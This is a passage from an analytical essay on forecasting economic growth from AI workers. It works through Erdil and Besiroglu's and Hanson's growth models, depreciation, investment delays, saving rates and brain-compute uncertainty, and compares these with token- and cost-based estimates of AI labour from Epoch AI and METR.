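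Doubling the cost of an AI worker cuts growth by 38% rather than half, because the economy can respond by giving each worker more equipment. This only slightly reduces the effect of errors in the brain estimate. If a brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s, an AI worker costs $150,000 instead of $15,000, growth at a 20% saving rate falls to 6%, and the doubling time rises to 11.5 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30% over a year, which is a continuous rate of only 26%. They required a continuous rate of 30%, slightly stricter than their definition needs. If an AI worker costs $15,000, the economy reaches the 26% rate by saving 17%.

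### Why the payback period gets longer

The model already includes the fall in wages that comes from adding workers. In 2019 the average American worker used $389,000 of capital, and by the formula one more worker added $78,000 to yearly output. A $15,000 AI worker that earned that much would repay its cost in a little over 2 months. In the model's long run, each AI worker has only $6,400 of other capital and adds $23,000 a year, so it repays its cost in 8 months.

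That makes the simple rule usable for a whole economy, as long as the payback period is based on what AI workers would earn once there were very many of them. With today's earnings of $78,000 and a 20% saving rate, the rule would give growth of 104% a year, over three times the model's long-run figure.

Economists chose exponents like 0.7 and 0.3 to fit economies where each worker has hundreds of thousands of dollars of equipment. This estimate applies the same exponents to an economy where each worker has about a sixtieth as much. An AI worker doesn't need a desk or a car, so it might manage with less equipment than a person does. But nobody has seen an economy with that mix of AI workers and equipment, and a different formula that fits today's data equally well could give a very different answer.

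### A faster start

The 104% is still roughly how fast the model economy would grow at first. Erdil and Besiroglu report only the long-run rate, which applies once AI workers and other capital have reached their balanced proportions. The US economy would start far from that balance, with very few workers relative to its equipment. The best strategy would be to spend all investment on AI workers for several years and have them use existing factories, offices and machines.

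Running their equations forward from the 2019 economy, with 20% of output saved and no wear, gives these times for the first doubling:

| Cost per AI worker | First doubling of output | Later doublings |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| $30,000 | 19 months | 3.7 years |
| $46,000 | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |
| $83,000 | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |

At $15,000, the fast phase would last five and a half years, until the economy reached the balanced proportions. By then the US would have 11 billion workers, nearly all of them AI, and 18 times its original output. At $46,000, the fast phase would last ten years, and output would reach eight times its original level.

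So Besiroglu's one-year figure is easier to defend as an estimate of the first doubling than as a rate the economy could keep up. At his $30,000 per AI worker, the first doubling takes 19 months if the economy saves 20% and about 9 months if it saves 40%. But the fast start depends even more on the assumption that existing equipment can serve several times as many workers. It also assumes that chip makers could fill the orders. At $15,000 per AI worker, US buyers alone would want about 430 million AI workers in the first year, so chip production would probably limit how fast the economy grew.

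### Chips that wear out

Erdil and Besiroglu leave depreciation out of their main result because they assume it is much smaller than the growth rate. That conflicts with their price calculation, where they assume in a footnote that a chip runs for three years. If chips last three years, the economy loses about a third of them each year, more than the model's predicted growth rate of 30%.

Growth stays above zero because only the AI workers wear out that fast. If other capital depreciates 5% a year (an illustrative figure), long-run growth at $15,000 and a 20% saving rate falls from 30% to 9%, so output doubles in about 8 years instead of 2.3. The paper's formula subtracts a weighted average of the two depreciation rates, which gives 5%. This is too low because the formula leaves out a shift in the mix of capital. The economy ends up with fewer AI workers per dollar of other capital, which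 makes each AI worker more productive.

An annual loss of a third of the chips is also slightly too high. In a growing stock, most chips are young, so fewer than a third would turn three years old in any one year. Allowing for this raises growth from 9% to about 11%, still far below the original 30%.

Another footnote in the paper considers what would happen if 30% of all capital, including buildings, wore out each year. According to the paper, the economy would only need to double its saving rate to 40%, as some East Asian countries have done. The arithmetic is right, since growth before wear would be 60%, and subtracting 30 points leaves 30%. But doubling the saving rate is enough only because AI workers are so cheap in the paper's example.

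| Long-run growth | $15,000, saving 20% | $15,000, saving 40% | $46,000, saving 20% | $46,000, saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wear | 30% | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Chips last five years | 16% | 45% | under 1% | 13% |
| Chips last three years | 9% | 37% | none | 7% |
| Everything loses 30% a year | none | 30% | none | none |

("None" means that the AI workforce grows to a certain size, after which all new investment goes on replacements.)

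At $46,000 per AI worker and a five-year chip life, the economy would have to save about 60% of its output for explosive growth to last. If it saved 20%, growth would start fast enough for output to double once, in about three and a half years, but would then fade as replacing old chips took up more and more of the budget. That would still transform the economy, but it would fall short of the sustained explosion in the headline result.

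L in the model counts workers, not dollars, so a chip that has lost half its resale value but still runs supplies as much labour as before. A common mistake is to take the depreciation rate from accountants' schedules or second-hand prices, which overstate the loss of labour. If owners scrap working chips because much better ones have come out, the model should include both the scrapping and the better chips. Counting the scrapping while holding the price of computing constant understates growth.

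### Investment that takes time

The model also assumes that money turns into working equipment immediately. An appendix to the paper relaxes this by making actual investment follow saving with a lag, as if each year's spending arrived gradually over the following years. The effect on growth reduces to a short equation. If the economy would grow at g without delays, and the average delay is D years, it grows at the rate x that satisfies:

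x × (1 + x × D) = g

| Average delay | Growth, where it would otherwise be 30% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 24% | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 21% | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 19% | 3.6 years |

A two-year delay in building factories would reduce a 3% growth rate to just 2.8%, because the economy would be only 6% larger by the time a factory was finished. At 30% growth, the economy would be little more than half as large when a factory was planned as when it opened.

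Erdil and Besiroglu work out a case in which the average delay is one divided by the growth rate, or 3.3 years here. The delay cuts growth to 62% of what it would have been, or about 19% a year. They conclude that delays can be "safely ignored" because the other inputs are so uncertain, and they call the reduction minor in the main text. That is reasonable for deciding whether growth would be 3% or 20%, but it understates the effect on their own question, because 19% is below their threshold for explosive growth.

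The appendix also appears to be mistaken in saying that delays matter only if they are much longer than 18 months. It assumes that a dollar of capital produces two-thirds of a dollar of output a year, but at $15,000 per AI worker, the model implies $1.51. Two-thirds is the payback period in years, so the appendix may have used that number where it needed the reciprocal. With the correct figure, delays begin to matter at around 8 months, which is less time than most factories take to build.

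### How much people would save

Growth before subtracting depreciation is proportional to the saving rate, so raising that rate from 20% to 40% would increase growth more than halving the cost of an AI worker. Today's saving rate may be a poor guide to how much people would invest in an economy with AI workers.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an economy with robot workers would invest far more than today's. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks they don't invest more because there would be nobody to staff additional factories. If robots could staff them, the return on building them would be much higher, and countries and companies would have to keep reinvesting to stay competitive.

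Binder uses data on what US industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of it. Under the simple rule, halving reinvestment would at least double the doubling time. So either "roughly every year" means closer to ten months, or consumer goods tie up less equipment than machinery does.

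Higher returns don't always make people save more. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has good reason to borrow and spend now. Trammell and Korinek say the saving rate could rise or fall. People who live off investments currently save more than people who live off wages, so shifting income from workers to owners should raise the rate. It could fall if most of the capital belonged to retirees who wanted to spend their money soon. They also show that, under standard assumptions about people's preferences, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if technology keeps improving.

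*GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, calculates the path of investment that a planner would choose to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, allowing for the cost of expanding quickly. This is more realistic than holding saving at 20% forever, but real investors might invest less than a planner would, because they may be unsure how much AI will be able to automate and because some of the benefits of their research go to other people. The model has optional settings to account for either reason.

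Reinvesting 20% to 50% of output seems reasonable for the first years. The low end assumes that people behave as they do now. The high end means consuming only half of output, which would be easier to accept if output had already doubled. Any higher rate needs an argument for why people would accept consuming so little.

### Hanson's model

An older model reaches similar growth rates without a brain estimate or a saving rate. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 working paper by the economist Robin Hanson, starts from an economy in which ordinary computers do a few jobs and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, building machines that replace people eventually becomes profitable.

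The model gives human labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02, and all other capital, including education, 0.5. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years. Before machine intelligence, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

When machines take over human jobs, labour's exponent moves to computers, which now have 0.27. The growth rate then takes two steps to calculate:

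1. A price that halves every two years is falling at a continuous rate of 34.7%. Multiplying this by 0.27 gives 9.4%, and adding the 1% from general technology makes 10.4%.
2. The extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output, and so on. The exponents on capital and computers add up to 0.77, so this feedback multiplies growth by 1 / (1 − 0.77), or 4.35. The result is 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months.

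Erdil and Besiroglu cite the model's growth rate as 40%. The same formula gives a growth rate of 51% with the 49% yearly improvement in computing performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. It gives 37% with the slower halving time of 2.5 years.

Nearly all this growth comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, growth after machine intelligence would be 1% × 4.35, or about 4.3% a year, no faster than before. In the 2023 model, by contrast, an economy with sufficiently cheap AI workers keeps growing fast even if technology stops improving.

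The difference comes from returns to scale. The exponents in the 2023 model add up to 1 once AI workers can replace people, so doubling everything that money can buy doubles output. In Hanson's model they add up to 0.77, so the same doubling raises output by only 71%, and growth from investment alone eventually fades. In that model, the saving rate affects how rich the economy is but not its long-run growth rate.

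Hanson chose 0.77 to be conservative, and the result is very sensitive to it. Raising all the exponents by 20% brings the doubling time below six months. Trammell and Korinek use a similar model in which the only input that investment can't increase is land and other natural resources, which earn less than 5% of income today. With a share of 5%, each 1% of technological progress produces 20% growth, compared with about 1.5% in an economy where only ordinary capital can expand.

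Hanson's other simplifications mostly make growth look faster. The model assumes that nothing wears out and that new machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them. It can also reserve some jobs for people, which slows growth less than one might expect. If customers insist that people do work with an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of labour's original share, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

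Hanson also defended the result by citing his projection from long-run economic history, which put the median date for a shift to doubling times of one to two years at around 2025. World output is still growing at about 3% a year. He had warned that the projection was very uncertain, and the model doesn't depend on the date, but the continued slow growth is a reason not to rely on that kind of extrapolation.

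### What better technology would add

The 2023 model's assumption of constant technology is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out falling hardware costs. If the cost of an AI worker halved every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for computing, the growth rate would double every 3.6 years. At $46,000 per AI worker and a 20% saving rate, growth before subtracting wear would rise from 14% to 27% in those 3.6 years. Ordinary technological progress of 1% a year would matter much less, raising the growth rate from 30% to only about 33% over ten years.

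AI workers could also do research, which would speed up technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu put this argument first in their paper. Unlike a machine, an invention can be used by everyone at once. If an economy doubles its workers and equipment, it can make twice as much with the technology it already has. If it also has twice as many researchers, its technology improves, and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

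The size of the effect depends on how much harder new ideas get to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared US productivity growth with research effort. Their figures imply that each 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%, so doubling research would raise productivity by 25%. If workers and equipment doubled too, output would be 2.5 times as high.

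Growth would then accelerate. Every time the economy doubled its inputs, each dollar of capital would produce 25% more, so the growth rate would rise by the same proportion. An economy that started at 30% a year would be growing at nearly 60% after three doublings.

This formula gives infinite output after about ten years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to slow growth first. The useful result is the condition for acceleration, which is surprisingly weak. The 0.32 from research plus the exponent on physical inputs must exceed 1. At the borderline exponent of 0.68, doubling all workers and equipment raises output by only 60%. So growth could speed up despite quite strong diminishing returns in production, provided AI did the research as well as the other work.

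Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion from the way manufacturing costs fall with experience. In the industries they looked at, costs typically halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. They expect the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, though they acknowledge that they don't have trustworthy data on robots.

In one version of the model in Hanson's paper, technology improves with production experience. Moving less than 4% of labour's exponent from people to machines then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. A model this sensitive probably isn't a good guide to the size of the effect, and Hanson left it out of his main estimates.

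The figure of 0.32 comes from human researchers, and AI might do better. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of 0.6 that corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession has grown. An AI developer could avoid that decline by copying its best system. Returns have also been much higher in some fields than in the economy as a whole. For semiconductors, the same calculation gives about 5, assuming chip research hasn't depended on advances in other fields.

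The number of researchers could also rise quickly. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if the software were as capable and efficient as a brain. The chips' total computing capacity has been doubling every ten months.

They are less sure that research alone could sustain explosive growth. If production still needed people, automating research would raise long-run growth only moderately at Bloom's estimate, because the economy couldn't produce computers and laboratories fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Some experiments also have to happen one after another, so adding researchers wouldn't speed them up. Useful knowledge may also come from making and selling things, in which case progress would still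 depend on factories and customers.

Erdil made a related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, using the history of the light bulb. Edison's basic idea of heating something until it glows was simple, but finding a filament that lasted took many experiments. Hardly anyone could then use the bulb because American homes had no electricity, so Edison also had to build power plants and lines. If most inventions are like that, better technology would arrive along with the investment boom and depend on how fast people and machines could build.

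## Carrying the uncertainty through to the doubling time

In the 2023 model, an economy that saves 20% of its output and pays $15,000 per AI worker doubles every 2.3 years if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. Plausible estimates of the brain's compute run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the easiest way to find the corresponding range of doubling times is to repeat the calculation for each power of ten.

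| Brain FLOP/s | Simple payback period | Growth rate, $15,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s | Doubling time | Doubling time, $46,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 to 2 days | 756% | 33 days | 73 days |
| 10^14 | 11 to 22 days | 151% | 5.5 months | 12 months |
| 10^15 | 3.6 to 7.2 months | 30% | 2.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10^16 | 3 to 6 years | 6% | 11.5 years | 25 years |
| 10^17 | 30 to 60 years | 1.2% | 58 years | 127 years |

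The payback column uses Besiroglu's spoken figures, a $30,000 chip for every 10^15 FLOP/s and a wage of $50,000 to $100,000. The other columns use the growth formula from Erdil and Besiroglu, with a 20% saving rate, continuous growth rates and no depreciation. The last column replaces their $15,000 with the full cost at late-2026 prices.

### Why growth changes less than the payback period

Each step down the table makes the payback period ten times longer but cuts growth only by a factor of five. The payback calculation holds the wage fixed, so an AI worker that costs ten times as much takes ten times as long to pay for itself.

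In the model, an AI worker that costs $15,000 gets $6,400 of other capital, and one that costs $150,000 gets $64,000. Ten times as much capital per worker roughly doubles what the worker produces, because capital has an exponent of 0.3 and 10^0.3 is about 2. The more expensive worker and its capital therefore cost ten times as much but produce only twice as much, so each dollar invested yields a fifth as much.

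The fivefold figure depends on that exponent. *GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, lets users set capital's exponent from 0.2 to 0.6. A tenfold change in the brain estimate changes growth by a factor of 6.3 when the exponent is 0.2 and by a factor of 2.5 when it is 0.6.

At 10^16 FLOP/s, chip lifetimes start to matter even in the simple calculation. The hardware costs $300,000 and lasts about five years. In that time, an AI worker earning $100,000 a year would bring in $500,000, a good return, but one earning $50,000 would bring in $250,000 and never repay its cost. At 10^15 FLOP/s, both would repay their cost several times over.

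### The top and bottom rows

The top row is not a forecast. At $150 per AI worker, US investment of $4 trillion a year would buy 27 billion of them in the first year, far more than any chip industry could supply. If money takes an average of two years to become working equipment, the doubling time rises from 33 days to about five months. So at this end of the table, growth depends much more on how fast people and machines can build than on the exact estimate of brain compute.

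The bottom row fails for the opposite reason. An AI worker that cost $1.5 million and added $78,000 a year to output, as one more US worker did in 2019, would take 19 years to repay its cost. Its chips would wear out long before that, so hardly anyone would buy one. Humans would still produce nearly everything, and the economy would grow at about its usual rate. The 58-year doubling time is longer than today's 23 years only because the model leaves out ordinary technological progress.

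Humans would also remain important for a long time at 10^16. If the US spent all $4 trillion of its yearly investment on AI workers at $150,000 each, it would add 27 million a year to a workforce of 180 million. If the chips lasted five years, the number of AI workers would level off at about 130 million unless investment grew.

### Which inputs matter most

The table compares the inputs by varying one at a time. The baseline is brain compute of 10^15 FLOP/s, $46,000 per AI worker, US productivity, 20% saving and no wear, which gives a doubling time of 5.0 years.

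| Input | Range, from slow growth to fast | Doubling time | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain compute | 10^17 to 10^13 FLOP/s | 127 years to 73 days | 630-fold |
| What an AI worker produces | World average at human hours, to US average around the clock | 13 to 1.8 years | 7-fold |
| Hardware cost for 10^15 FLOP/s | $184,000 to $15,000 | 13 to 2.3 years | 6-fold |
| Saving rate | 20% to 50% | 5.0 to 2.0 years | 2.5-fold |
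| Chip life | Three years to no wear | No lasting growth, to 5.0 years | Depends on the other inputs |

(The top hardware cost assumes that chips reach only 10% of their peak speed instead of 40%.)

The second row replaces the wage, because wages in the model follow from productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted productivity to the US, but *GATE* gives figures for the world: output of about $110 trillion a year, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of capital. With these, the same formula gives a technology level of about 900, compared with 2,337 for the US, and growth falls by 61%. At the world's saving rate of 27% and $46,000 per AI worker, output would double in a little under ten years. This is probably a better starting point than the US version for forecasting world output.

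Chip life is hard to rank against the other inputs because wear subtracts from growth, whereas they multiply it. Suppose chips last five years and other capital loses 5% of its value annually. If a brain takes 10^14 FLOP/s, wear lengthens the doubling time only from 12 months to 15 or 16. But growth can't last unless the rate before wear exceeds about 13%, which at a 20% saving rate requires an AI worker to cost less than about $49,000. The $46,000 worker barely qualifies, and a brain estimate of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to turn slow growth into no growth.

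How fast other capital wears out matters less. *GATE* allows rates from 0.3% to 20% a year. If an AI worker costs $15,000 and chips last five years, growth falls from about 18% to 10% across that range.

### Combining the ranges

To estimate how likely the extreme results are, a forecaster needs a probability distribution for every input; varying one input at a time isn't enough. The usual method is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result and repeats this many thousands of times.

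This formula is simple enough to do by hand if the inputs are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An input is then as likely to be ten times above its median as ten times below. Multiplying log-normal inputs gives a log-normal result. The example below assumes these medians and 90% ranges:

| Input | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Brain compute | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 |
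| Hardware cost for 10^15 FLOP/s | $46,000 | A factor of 4 either way |
| Productivity | US average | A factor of 2.7 either way |
| Saving rate | 32% | 20% to 50% |

It also assumes that the inputs are independent, technology and prices stay constant, nothing wears out and builders can keep up. The range for the doubling time then takes four steps:

1. Express each factor as a power of ten. The brain range is 2 powers of ten either way, hardware 0.60, productivity 0.43 and saving 0.20.
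2. Multiply the first two by 0.7, their exponent in the growth formula. This gives 1.40 and 0.42.
3. Square all four numbers, add them and take the square root. The result is 1.54.
4. Raise ten to that power, which gives a factor of about 34.

The median doubling time is 3.2 years, and the 90% range is **34 days to 110 years**, a factor of 34 in each direction. Measured by the squares in step 3, the brain estimate contributes 83% of the uncertainty, productivity and hardware about 8% each, and saving 2%. Knowing the brain figure exactly would reduce the factor from 34 to 4, while knowing the other three inputs exactly would reduce it only to 25.

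Independence is a questionable assumption. If AI workers turn out to be very productive, for example, buyers will probably bid up the price of chips. But even if productivity and hardware cost were perfectly correlated, the factor would drop only to 26, because most of the uncertainty comes from the range for brain compute.

Adding wear changes the picture more:

| | No wear | Chips last five years |
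|---|---|---|
| Median doubling time | 3.2 years | 9 years |
| Explosive growth | 47% | 38% |
| Slower but lasting growth | 53% | 21% |
| No lasting growth from AI workers | 0% | 41% |

With wear included, the middle outcome is the least likely of the three. Reporting only the nine-year median would suggest moderately fast growth, when the model mostly predicts either explosive growth or a boom that fades.

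### What the percentages mean

The 38% and 47% describe how often one formula gives a certain result under one set of assumed ranges, not the probability of explosive growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same warning about a more elaborate simulation of whether AI could speed up its own development enough to keep the process going. The two conditions this requires both hold in 49% of 200,000 draws, but the paper says this share isn't a probability, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence.

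The same paper ranks its inputs by how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, if researchers knew each input's exact value. The rate at which AI gets more efficient at a fixed task accounts for 45%, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. Here too, better evidence on that one rate would reduce the uncertainty more than refining all the other inputs.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if human-level AI arrives, which on their scale means a probability of 33% to 66%. The percentages in the table are similar, but they don't support that judgement, because Erdil and Besiroglu also weighed regulation, bottlenecks and slow adoption, which the formula leaves out.

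The range for the brain deserves the most scrutiny, because 10^13 to 10^17 may be too narrow. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives these for one kind of brain model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% |

Only 60% of the probability falls between 10^13 and 10^17. If the example above gave that range 60% instead of 90%, the doubling time would run from two days to about two thousand years. Before accounting for wear, the share with explosive growth would still be 48%, because the median brain figure would not change. Carlsmith's table puts slightly more than half the probability above 10^15. Raising the median to 2 × 10^15 to reflect this lowers the share to 43%.

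He stresses that these probabilities apply to that kind of model, not to the least computation that could do the brain's work. He finds it very plausible that simulating every neuron is overkill, which would justify lower numbers.

### If the software arrives in ten years

All these results use today's hardware prices. A tenfold fall in the cost of computing has the same effect as a tenfold lower estimate of brain compute, so it moves every result up one row in the first table. In Epoch AI's longer-run data on GPUs, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or rose tenfold in about eight years. Epoch AI found a faster rate of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, at which a tenfold gain takes just under six years.

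| Brain FLOP/s | Doubling time at late-2026 prices | In 2036, on the longer-run trend | In 2036, at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 73 days | 10 days | 4 to 5 days |
| 10^14 | 12 months | 51 days | 23 days |
| 10^15 | 5.0 years | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10^16 | 25 years | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 10^17 | 127 years | 18 years | 8 years |

(These figures assume $46,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s today, 20% saving and no wear.)

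At today's prices, explosive growth requires brain compute to be below about 4 × 10^14. By 2036 that limit would rise to 7 × 10^15 on the slower price trend and 2 × 10^16 on the faster one. Ten years of falling hardware prices could therefore matter more than any plausible change in saving, and they make the argument for fast growth much less dependent on a low estimate of brain compute.

The trend might not continue, though physical limits are unlikely to stop it that soon. *GATE* puts the ceiling for the current kind of chip at about 100,000 times today's performance per dollar, with a hundredfold uncertainty either way. Prices can also rise for years at a time. According to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), many servers with Nvidia chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because memory has become more expensive. If the whole cost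 of an AI worker rose by 15%, the doubling time would rise from 5.0 to 5.6 years.

Software may lower costs faster than hardware does. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that excludes hardware gains, which is a fall of about threefold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions. If the cost of AI workers fell at that rate after they first appeared, it would drop by one row of the table about every two years. But a whole job is much harder to do cheaply than a benchmark, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue once AI workers needed less compute than the brain.

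Falling prices also give buyers a reason to wait. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, the same computing costs a third less after twelve months. If a brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s, postponing a $300,000 purchase for a year saves about $99,000 and gives up $50,000 to $100,000 in earnings, so waiting can be the better choice. At 10^15, waiting saves less than $10,000 and gives up the same earnings. Ignoring interest and wear, waiting makes sense if the payback period is longer than about three years, or four on the slower trend. This would delay the start of a boom in the cases where AI workers are only marginally profitable.

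### Common errors

- **Quoting the median as a prediction.** In the example without wear, the median is 3.2 years, but half of the probability lies below nine months or above 14 years.
- **Averaging doubling times.** The five doubling times for the $15,000 worker average 14 years, mostly because of the last one. Averaging the five growth rates instead gives a doubling time of 4.4 months, mostly because of the first. It is better to report the median, a range and the share of cases above some threshold.
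- **Combining all the best or worst values.** Setting all four inputs to the ends of their 90% ranges gives doubling times from 4 days to 900 years. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are at least that favourable is about 6 in a million.
- **Assuming that medians carry through every formula.** When growth depends on the slower of two processes, such as earning money and building factories, the median result can be worse than either median alone. In the simulation of AI research, the two conditions had median scores of 1.07 and 2.01, where anything above 1 is a pass. The median of the lower score in each draw was 0.99.

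## Checking the brain-based figure against working AI systems

Most of the uncertainty in the doubling time comes from the brain estimate, and neuroscientists may not narrow it soon. But AI systems now do some of the work that people do, so a forecaster can measure how much computation those systems use instead of estimating how much the brain uses. Very little of this evidence existed in 2020, when Carlsmith settled on 10^15 FLOP/s. The main weakness of this evidence is that AI still does only part of most jobs, so nobody can measure how much computation a whole one takes.

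### Counting workers in tokens

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run, counting only tasks that its GPT-5 model could already do. It divided the number of tokens GPT-5 produced in a day by the number needed for one person's daily work.

There are two ways to get the first number:

1. **From the chips.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running its models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 uses an estimated 50 billion to 300 billion of its stored numbers for each token. At two operations each, a token costs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. That allows 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.
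2. **From usage.** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, they come to 16 trillion tokens. Developers who connect their own programs to the model might add a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month at around that time, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

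The second number is harder to estimate because people don't work in tokens. One option is to assume that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million people. But this also assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other option uses tests by METR, a research group that gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people take on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match eight hours of work by 2.4 million to 24 million people.

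Epoch AI gave weight to both options and arrived at a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. That range is wide, spanning a factor of about 750, but it is narrower than the range for the brain's computation, which spans a factor of 10,000.

### How far apart the two methods are

A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day could run only about 100,000 of them. Epoch AI made the same comparison and put the gap at about 500-fold, but its rounded figures of 7 million and 100,000 give a 70-fold gap.

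Part of the 70-fold gap arises because the digital workers work eight hours a day while the brains run around the clock. If both work eight hours, the same computation supports about 350,000 brains and the gap falls to 20-fold.

| Basis | Needed for one eight-hour day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
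| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |

A digital worker at the median of 7 million uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s during working hours, which is toward the lower end of the 10^13 to 10^17 range for the brain.

An investor can't use the 20-fold figure directly, because it compares amounts of computation, not hardware. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed, and 10^25 FLOP a day works out at about 12% of peak speed for an H100. The earlier estimate of an AI worker's cost assumed 40%. At 40%, an H100 does about 0.8 hours of a brain's work per hour. The estimate of 7 million digital workers implies 4.9 hours of human work per H100-hour, about six times as much. At the bottom of the range, 400,000 workers, an H100-hour does 0.3 hours of human work, less than the brain-based figure.

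The two methods don't contradict each other. The token count suggests that 10^15 FLOP/s is more than enough for the kind of task GPT-5 could do in 2025. With six times as much work per chip, the $46,000 AI worker would cost about $7,500. In the 2023 growth model, with 20% of output saved and no wear, output would then double in about 17 months instead of five years. These figures hold only if the same efficiency extends to everything else that workers do. There is good reason to doubt that, because the tasks AI learned first are probably the ones it does with the least computation, and the average leaves out any task it can't do at any price.

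### What a finished task costs

METR's tests also give costs in dollars. Milkweed's *Compute as People* collects figures from two METR papers. In one, METR valued an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, and more than 80% of the successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have. The other covers RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, where an eight-hour AI run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens and cost $123. METR paid its human experts an average of $1,855.

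From these papers, Milkweed estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, or two hours of work per H100-hour, which is between the brain-based 0.8 and the 4.9 from the token count. The conversion crudely assumes that all of the roughly $6 AI companies charge for an hour's worth of expert work pays for H100 time at about $12 an hour. In October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour, so $6 would buy more than two hours. But only a fraction of what users pay goes to the hardware's owner. If that fraction is 20% to 30%, as Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic suggest, the two errors roughly cancel.

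Milkweed then applied the ratio to the 4 million H100-equivalents that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2024. Those chips could do the work of 8 million experts at any moment, which is under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. But because the chips run 168 hours a week and people work about 40, they could do the work of about 34 million full-time workers, or 3%.

Epoch AI used a lower wage and got a similar result. An engineer costs $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10, at $10 per million tokens.

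The trouble with all these comparisons is what they leave out. METR's 80% covers only successful runs, and on RE-Bench the people and the AI systems got the same amount of time, which doesn't mean they achieved the same results. Failures add to the bill, and so does the time someone spends finding them. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files and running programs.)

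Suppose a three-hour task costs $30 for an agent to attempt, and a person takes half an hour to check each result, which costs $27 at the average US rate of $54 an hour. At a 46% success rate, the agent needs 2.2 attempts on average to produce one good result, for a total of $124. An employee would cost $162. The AI's cost advantage is therefore about 1.3-fold, compared with about fivefold if you count only a single attempt without checking. This may still overstate the advantage, because it assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and some tasks may be beyond the agent however often it tries.

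### Why memory can run out before FLOP/s

The brain calculation measures hardware by how much arithmetic it can do, but agents often run short of memory first. For every token in a session, a language model produces numbers that it reuses later, and the chip stores them in the KV cache. The chip has to read the whole cache to write each new token. Agents can share the model, but each needs its own cache, which grows with everything the agent reads or writes.

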